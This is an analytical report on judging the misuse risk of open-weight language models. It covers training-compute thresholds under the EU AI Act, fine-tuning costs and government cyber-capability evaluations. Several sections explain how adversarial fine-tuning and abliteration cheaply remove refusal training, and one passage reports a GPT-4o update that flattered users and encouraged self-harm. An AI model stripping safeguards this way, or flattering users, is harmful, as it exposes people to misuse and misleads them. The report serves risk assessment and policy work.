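# Indicators of misuse risk from open-weight language models trained with about 10^25 operations

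## Models of about 10^25 operations and what open weights allow

An open-weight language model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model can predict and generate text. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, they store much of what the model has learned. Examples of open-weight models are Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights on private servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because its developer can publish the weights and disclose almost nothing about the training data.

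Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders run it on their own machines, adapt it to their work and study it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, used open-weight models for part of its investigation after OpenAI agents broke into its servers. The company turned to them because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

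Open weights also let a person who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon retrain the model before using it. Before release, a developer therefore has to judge what the model could do after strangers have changed it, and the evidence for that judgement is indirect. In this report, an indicator is any observable signal that bears on whether a model would give serious help to an attacker after retraining. Examples include the amount of computation used to train the model, a test score, a refusal rate, and the result of an experiment in which the developer plays the attacker.

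### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, points out that a developer can estimate training compute before development starts and knows it before deployment. This makes training compute a convenient way to sort models by size. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, has high-impact capabilities.

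The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters that are active for each token and D the number of tokens in the training run. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The factor of 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, at a cost of about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, or 4N.

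Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example because its developer published the inputs. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gave the model 405 billion parameters and trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with the figure that the team itself reports. A model of 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens.

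The total parameter count in a press release is a poor guide to the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only these active parameters in its compute estimates. By this method, a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion of them per token would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 40 trillion tokens. That is about a quarter of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, although the hypothetical model is more than twice as large on disk.

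One can also calculate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models and allows an error of 30%, so the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 × 10^25 means little. Under those guidelines, the total for the largest models includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of unpublished synthetic data, but not evaluations or failed experiments.

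### What changes when the weights are public

Developers use two kinds of safeguards to protect models. System-level safeguards, such as filters that screen questions and answers or checks on who the customer is, operate outside the weights. Model-level safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, are trained into the weights.

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides which system-level safeguards to keep. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, but users can run Llama 3.1 405B without it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tools well worth releasing but call them trivial to disable.

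Users who download an open-weight model receive its model-level safeguards, but they can also change them. Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text at enormous scale, and in post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and improves particular skills. The Llama Team added its safety measures in post-training, but it also published the pre-trained version, so users who wanted a model without refusal training could download that one. When a developer publishes only the post-trained model, users can still train the refusals away, and thousands of text models modified in this way already circulate.

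The developer also cannot monitor how people use the model. Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system the company oversees. When people run a model on their own hardware, nobody has equivalent logs of its use.

Finally, releasing a model's weights is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could go back to the earlier version because it controlled every copy in use. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when they wrote. If OpenAI took down its download page, the existing copies would still work.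 A developer can withdraw a closed model once somebody notices a mistake in judging its risk, but it can't recall open weights, which is why evidence gathered before release matters so much.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data or tasks, at a small fraction of the original cost. Companies use it to teach a model the vocabulary of a trade or the format of their documents. An attacker could use it for two purposes, one much harder than the other.

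If the model already has the relevant knowledge but refuses to share it, an attacker only has to remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues read the research as showing that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that post-training mostly leaves it in place. Removing the refusals therefore takes little work. They also report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone leading safety-training methods within dozens of steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a batch of examples. Abliteration, a direct edit to the weights that suppresses refusals, can achieve the same result. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken refusals, so some users will end up with a less guarded model without trying to.

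If the model would answer but is not good enough, the attacker has to supply either worked examples from people who have the skill or practice tasks with a way to score the attempts. This takes more computation, and someone has to be able to tell whether the training worked. The difficulty varies by field. A computer can check automatically whether code gains access to a practice machine, so a model can practise thousands of times overnight, but a person has to test a laboratory procedure at a bench. It is unclear how much the supply of training data holds attackers back in general, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

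Malicious fine-tuning trains a model to comply with harmful requests, to perform better at harmful tasks, or both. Developers sometimes do this themselves as a test. A test that only removes refusals measures the capabilities the published model already has, so it gives at best a lower bound on what a determined group could build from that model.

### What a fine-tune costs

A fine-tune of 10^22 FLOP, or 0.1% of 10^25, is a useful reference point for how much computation such a group might use. On a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that allows about four billion tokens of further training, which is far more than anybody needs to remove refusals and enough for a serious attempt at teaching the model a skill.

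Assume that one graphics processor (GPU) performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then:

10^22 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 7,000 GPU-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour the bill is about $14,000. Sixty-four processors would finish the job in four and a half days.

The assumed speed is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a processor released in 2022 and still common in data centres. It is about 40% of the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and the Llama Team achieved between 38% and 43% of peak when it trained its largest model. A less experienced group would probably achieve less.

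H100 rental prices have risen, so the $14,000 estimate, which assumes $2 an hour, is now close to the best case. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the bottom of the usual on-demand range at $2 in August and September 2025 and $2.20 by January 2026, and it lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand listing of $3.92 in early November, with one provider at $1.79. The same job costs about $19,000 at $2.74 and about $27,000 at $3.92.

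The table shows the same arithmetic for jobs of other sizes. The first row is for training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each, a plausible amount of data for removing refusals.

| Job | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3.92 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens on a 405B model | 6 × 10^18 | 4 | $8 | $17 |
| 0.01% of 10^25 | 10^21 | 700 | $1,400 | $2,700 |
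| 0.1% of 10^25 | 10^22 | 7,000 | $14,000 | $27,000 |
| 1% of 10^25 | 10^23 | 70,000 | $140,000 | $270,000 |
| Training from scratch | 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million | $27 million |

These figures cover only processor rental and leave out wages, data and failed runs. They also understate the cost of methods in which the model learns by attempting tasks, since generating the attempts uses the processors less efficiently than ordinary training does. Memory adds to the cost too. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model fill 810 gigabytes, more than ten H100s can hold, and full training needs several times that. Multiplying the 10^22 bill by five to allow for all this gives between $70,000 and $136,000, which a small company or a well-funded criminal group could pay. The developer has already spent the millions in the bottom row, and anyone who downloads the published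 weights gets the benefit. A lack of data or expertise is more likely to hold an attacker back than the price of computation.

### Capability and propensity

A model's capability and its propensity are easy to confuse in test results. Capability is what the model can do when someone makes a competent effort to get the most out of it. Evaluators call that effort elicitation, and it may involve better prompts, software tools or fine-tuning. Propensity is what the model tends to do when asked, including which requests it refuses.

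For a closed model, both capability and propensity matter. If the model could explain a dangerous procedure but reliably refuses, the refusal protects against misuse, because the developer controls the weights and can keep the refusal in place. Once the weights are public, users can set the propensity themselves. They can cheaply modify a capable model that refuses all harmful requests so that it refuses none. A weak model that agrees to every request may produce alarming transcripts and still be of no use to anyone.

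Refusals can also hide a model's capability in testing. Suppose a model is asked 100 hazardous questions, refuses 70, and answers 24 of the other 30 correctly, for a score of 24%. If the refused questions were no harder than the rest, the same model without its refusals would score about 80%. The lower figure describes the model as shipped, but it would badly understate what the model could do after release, once someone removes the refusals.

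An open-weight model's propensity to refuse harmful requests still matters because many people use the published version unaltered. A refusal may stop someone who is acting on impulse and would not bother to find a modified copy. But propensity is very little help in estimating the risk from attackers willing to use a modified copy, who are the main concern in the release decision.

### Four questions to ask of an indicator

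Any signal that a developer might rely on invites the same four questions.

1. Does it track capability after fine-tuning?
2. How often does it miss a dangerous model?
3. How often does it raise a false alarm over a harmless one?
4. Does it arrive before release?

Whether an indicator tracks capability after fine-tuning depends largely on what the evaluator did to the model before testing it. A refusal rate measured on the published version tracks propensity. A knowledge test comes closer to tracking that capability, provided that refusals do not lower the score, but it can still understate what the model would do after an attacker trained it for the task. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contained no tests of modified versions, and knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before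 release.

Misses and false alarms trade off. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and an indicator misses 20% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It flags 8 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false, and it still misses 2 dangerous models. A stricter threshold would catch one or both of those but raise more false alarms. In practice, nobody has a list of models known to be dangerous that could be used to measure these rates. Researchers mostly have to compare an easily measured indicator with a more thorough one and treat the second as correct, though it may be wrong.

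A developer can later publish a model it wrongly withheld but cannot take back one it wrongly published, which is a reason to tolerate a fair number of false alarms, though only up to a limit. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that open weights seemed to him at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, as CBS News reports. The risk that matters for the decision is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. Wrongly publishing a dangerous model adds less of this risk when an equally dangerous one is already in circulation.

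The indicators become available at very different times. A developer knows roughly how much computation a model will take before training begins. Capability tests need at least a partly trained model. Fine-tuning experiments need something close to the final weights and take weeks, and commercial pressure tends to shorten the time available for them. Reports of actual misuse are the most direct evidence, but they come after copies of the weights have spread, so they can inform only the decision about the next model.

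## Training compute as a warning sign

Training compute is the earliest of the indicators, but it does not show whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen. It is useful only to the extent that more compute reliably produces more capable models, and that link has weakened since EU lawmakers set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### The 10^25 line in EU law

Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) has such capabilities. Providers of models in this class, meaning the people or companies that develop them and put them on the market under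 their own names, have extra duties.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that lawmakers chose the 10^25 figure to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. The threshold therefore marks a position near the frontier of 2023, not a point at which models become able to help someone build a weapon.

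A provider must estimate its compute before the main training run and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although protection against theft matters little once the weights are public. Developers outside the EU have the same duties, because the Commission's guidelines treat a first upload to a public download site as placing a model on the EU market. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

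Below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence need not write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. If the provider is based outside the EU, it also need not appoint a representative there. Providers of models with systemic risk lose all three exemptions, even if they publish the weights. The exemptions only cover paperwork, so the bigger change for an open-weight developer at 10^25 is the new duty to test the model and manage its risks.

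Providers can contest the presumption when they notify the Commission. They carry the burden of proof, and their duties continue while the Commission considers the case. They can submit actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the architecture and training data. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model harmless. This is right for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

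The legal test is also less suited to open weights because it defines "high-impact" relative to the most advanced models. A provider can therefore win its case by showing that its model has fallen well behind them. A model that ranked among the most advanced in 2024 may no longer qualify today, even though its ability to guide someone through an attack has not changed. Its marginal risk may have fallen, but showing that requires separate evidence.

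The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute. The others cover the types of input and output, benchmark and evaluation results, and the model's reach, including its number of registered users. None of the criteria covers whether the weights are public, and a count of registered users makes little sense for a model that people download and run privately.

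*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Any rule based on compute alone can miss specialised biological models.

The AI Act's threshold was still 10^25 operations on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can change it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission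 note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

The United States once had a similar rule with a higher threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

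### The case for compute and the case against

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the use of compute with evidence from scaling laws. These are empirical relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. More compute lowers the loss predictably, and a lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks.

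Training compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company can verify it without seeing how the model works. A developer who wanted to escape regulation might be able to lower a model's benchmark scores while keeping it useful, but drastically cutting training compute would make the model worse.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8, and each quantity depended linearly and only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.5. The real relationships are more complicated, because some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss falls, performance on a few tasks gets worse with scale, and risk also depends on how many attackers there are and how well society can respond. Heim and Koessler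 would therefore use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability evaluations would then determine which safeguards those models need.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether compute is a good enough proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. She cited, among other evidence, newer small models that were overtaking older large ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, released a year earlier, with about a fifth of the training computation by the 6ND estimate. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role a threshold can play, and they expect any change in the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

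Both sides regard training compute as an imperfect proxy, so much of their dispute depends on how quickly it gets worse. Developments since 2024 favour Hooker on that point, but they do not refute the case for using compute as a first filter.

### Better methods need less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It improves with better architectures, data and training methods. If it rises by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability after t years is

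C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP needs about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and about 3.7 × 10^23 after three.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. The estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 1.8- to 5.3-fold reduction in compute each year.

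| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years for what once took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 3.6 × 10^23 |

Even the slowest of these rates takes the capability well below the line within two years.

Evidence from recent open-weight models is patchier and comes mostly from their developers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports Moonshot AI's estimate that Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, measured as improvement for a given amount of compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest family of models, allows a rough check of the general trend. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the pre-trained version of the small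 V4-Flash beat that of the older V3.2 on most benchmarks. By the 6ND estimate, training V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. V3.2 builds on DeepSeek-V3, whose original training run alone took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V4-Flash therefore did better with at most about three quarters of the compute used for V3.2.

Efficiency also explains why critics who agree that the 10^25 threshold is outdated can disagree about whether to raise or lower it. One reason to raise it is that cheaper hardware lets more and smaller companies train models above it. But better methods also make a given dangerous capability possible further below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. The second argument matters more for judging whether a particular open-weight model could help an attacker, though a regulator who wants to supervise only the most advanced models may find the first stronger.

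### Learning from stronger models

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, often on text the stronger model has written. The student gains abilities from the stronger model, but its own training compute does not include the compute used to develop them.

Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP, generates a trillion tokens of training text for a student model. At two operations per active parameter for each token, generating the text takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the student takes another 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's developer counts the compute used to generate the text, provided the text is not public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student's total is therefore 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a tenth of the 10^25 threshold, even though it learned from a model trained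 with ten times the threshold.

A follower can also save on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12% and 23%. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A company that learns from its rivals which ideas work can skip some of this spending, and it can also train on their models' answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. With figures from only three companies, they consider the evidence inconclusive on whether followers catch up more cheaply.

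Outsiders often cannot tell how much of a model's capability comes from a stronger one. Distillation is central to DeepSeek V4, but the teacher models DeepSeek describes are its own specialised ones. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* found no confirmation in the technical report of the common suspicion that the company also distils from GPT or Claude.

### Training after pre-training and thinking at the time of use

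After pre-training, developers often train a model further, for example with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a good score on a task. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, training after pre-training usually added about 1% to a model's compute. The most they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model, so they advised regulators to count only pre-training. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the bottom of that range, a model pre-trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to add such improvements, so the compute the developer used does not limit how capable the model may become.

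This has become a bigger issue with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the 10^25 cut-off might not capture the real source of these models' capabilities unless regulators interpreted cumulative training compute very broadly. The Commission has since adopted a fairly broad reading, which includes any computation that directly updates the model's parameters. This only partly solves the problem, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning counts the same as one spent on pre-training, even if it adds far more capability.

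Users can also often improve a reasoning model's performance by using more compute when they run it, letting it write more intermediate steps or make many attempts at a problem. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash performed comparably to the larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when allowed to reason at greater length, although its pre-training took only about a quarter of the compute. It still trailed V4-Pro on knowledge tests and on the harder tasks that require a model to act over many steps.

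This extra thinking takes far less compute than training. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token, so an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP, excluding the extra compute needed to handle long texts. A thousand attempts take 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used to pre-train the model. Someone running an open-weight model can use as much compute as they can afford. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing compute thresholds, found that none of them imposes any obligation based on the compute used to run a model.

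### Where the leading open-weight models stand

The table applies the 6ND estimate to models whose developers have published the inputs. The FLOP figures are estimates and cover pre-training only, except for Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta gives the total.

| Model (developer) | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
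| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 (estimate) | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 2025 | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 (estimate) | 22% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 (estimate) | 48% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 2026 | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 (estimate) | 59% |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 (estimate) | 68% |
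| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 (estimate) | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 (estimate) | 97% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2026 | about 50 billion (estimate) | undisclosed | unknown | unknown |

The only model in the table clearly above 10^25 operations is the oldest, Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. DeepSeek claims that V4-Pro, in its strongest setting, set a new standard for open models, but it was trained with far less compute than Llama 3.1 405B. Using 10^25 operations as a test of danger would therefore flag the 2024 model and miss every 2026 model in the table that has a compute figure.

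V4-Pro's pre-training compute is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3%, below the 10^25 threshold. If later training added only 1%, as was usual in 2024, the total would stay just below the threshold. If it added 14%, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek describes the later training but does not clearly state how much compute it used.

DeepSeek's method for that training makes the computation harder to count. It first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, using example answers and then reinforcement learning. It then distilled them into a single model. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but not the training of parent models used in distillation. DeepSeek could argue that the specialists are parents and that only the last step counts. The simple formula also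 leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, which for V4-Pro gives a range of 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25.

It is even harder to tell whether Kimi K3 crossed 10^25 operations, because at launch Moonshot had not disclosed how many of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token or how much text it trained on. With an estimated 50 billion active parameters, K3 would reach 10^25 operations at about 33 trillion training tokens. If Moonshot used as many tokens as it did for Kimi K2.5, the total would be about 9.2 × 10^24 operations with 50 billion active parameters and slightly over 10^25 with 55 billion.

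Heim and Koessler are right that a developer cannot evade a compute threshold by a wide margin without losing capability. But a company whose model would land just over the threshold could leave out the last 3% of its training data and avoid the EU's extra duties with hardly any effect on the model. Models trained with just under 10^25 operations therefore need the same capability tests as models just over it.

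### When a modified model counts as new

The threshold applies to the company that trains a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who downloads the weights and changes them may also become a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical sign of such a change is that it takes more than a third of the original training compute.

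For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the limit is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching it would take about 2.3 million GPU-hours, or $4.6 million at $2 an hour. A fine-tune of 10^22 FLOP, which costs tens of thousands of dollars in processor rental, is about 330 times below this limit and nearly 1,300 times below the limit for Llama 3.1 405B. If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate the original compute of a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

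The European Commission set the limit relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same new data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high limit as a way to let most developers adapt existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

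The one-third limit is a reasonable way to divide paperwork between companies, but the size of a modification is a very poor measure of its danger. Removing the refusals of Llama 3.1 405B could take roughly two million times less computation than the limit. A court or the Commission could still decide that such a change significantly alters the systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding. Criminal law also applies to misuse whatever the amount of compute, but neither it nor such a decision gives a developer any warning before release.

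One reason the guidelines give for placing duties on those who extensively modify a model is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. This implies that the original developer should anticipate the effects of smaller changes, including nearly every fine-tune an attacker could afford. Heim and Koessler likewise recommend that a thorough evaluation use fine-tuning and other improvements to draw out a model's full capabilities.

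## Capability tests and the lag behind closed models

Capability tests measure how many tasks a model completes, so they show improvements that training compute does not reflect. Epoch AI combines the results of many such tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on this index, while the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126, even though it took more than three times as much compute to train. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

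Judging whether a model would help an attacker requires tests that resemble the harmful activity more closely than a general index does. Much of the public evidence of this kind on recent open-weight models comes from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They test models with question sets, hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks.

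### Question sets and the gap in biology

Question sets are the easiest tests to run because they come with an answer key. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the open-weight GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of them correctly. Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April 2026, answered 92.9% correctly, a difference within the margin of error. On a test of building exploits, however, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. Nearly all strong models now do well on GPQA-Diamond, so it no longer separates models whose practical skills differ widely.

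CAISI's assessment tests for biological weapons risk only with question sets, which don't measure whether a model could help someone make such weapons. GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems on which GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, mix biology with other sciences and are not about weapons. CAISI also gave the model a private set of sensitive biological questions, but it graded the answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer could still get a high mark.

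The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber capabilities, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. These government tests therefore do not show whether GLM-5.2 or K3 could give someone accurate help with a pathogen. A developer who wanted to find out before publishing the weights would need biology tests that check for correct answers, which would still measure knowledge rather than laboratory skill.

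### Exploits and capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model proves that it has broken in by producing the text. A computer can check the result, so evaluators can run hundreds of attempts without a human judge. CAISI's capture-the-flag benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of them, and OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 solved about 71%.

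ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to professional work. It contains 41 real vulnerabilities from after 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen flags mark its progress, from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run code of their choice on the target. The score is the share of available flags that the model captures, so a model can earn a fair score without finishing an attack. The benchmark does not test whether a model can find new vulnerabilities.

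AISI compared open and closed models on 70 tasks from its own collection of narrow cyber tasks, which covers skills such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, and 19 suit someone with three to ten. Only 8 require more than ten years of experience, so a single task at this expert level changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

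No single benchmark of this kind can represent cyber capability as a whole. GPT-5.5 scores 5 points higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond but more than 16 points lower on ExploitBench.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per run, and the evaluators record how far it gets.

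Ranges test reliability over many steps as well as skill, because each step depends on the ones before it. If a model had a 95% chance of passing each step and could not retry, it would finish all 32 steps in 19% of runs (0.95^32). At 90% per step, it would finish in 3% of runs. Real models can retry, so these figures are too low, but a modest gain in reliability at each step can still produce a large gain in completed attacks.

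The Last Ones is also easier than a real target. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route through it. Nobody defends the network, it has no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A completed run is evidence that the model could attack a small, badly protected network, but it does not show whether the model could attack a company with a competent security team.

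### The results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026 and published no cyber results of its own. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and its cyber capabilities on a par with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Kimi K3 overtook it a month later. The table shows the results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

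| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | none reported | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 |

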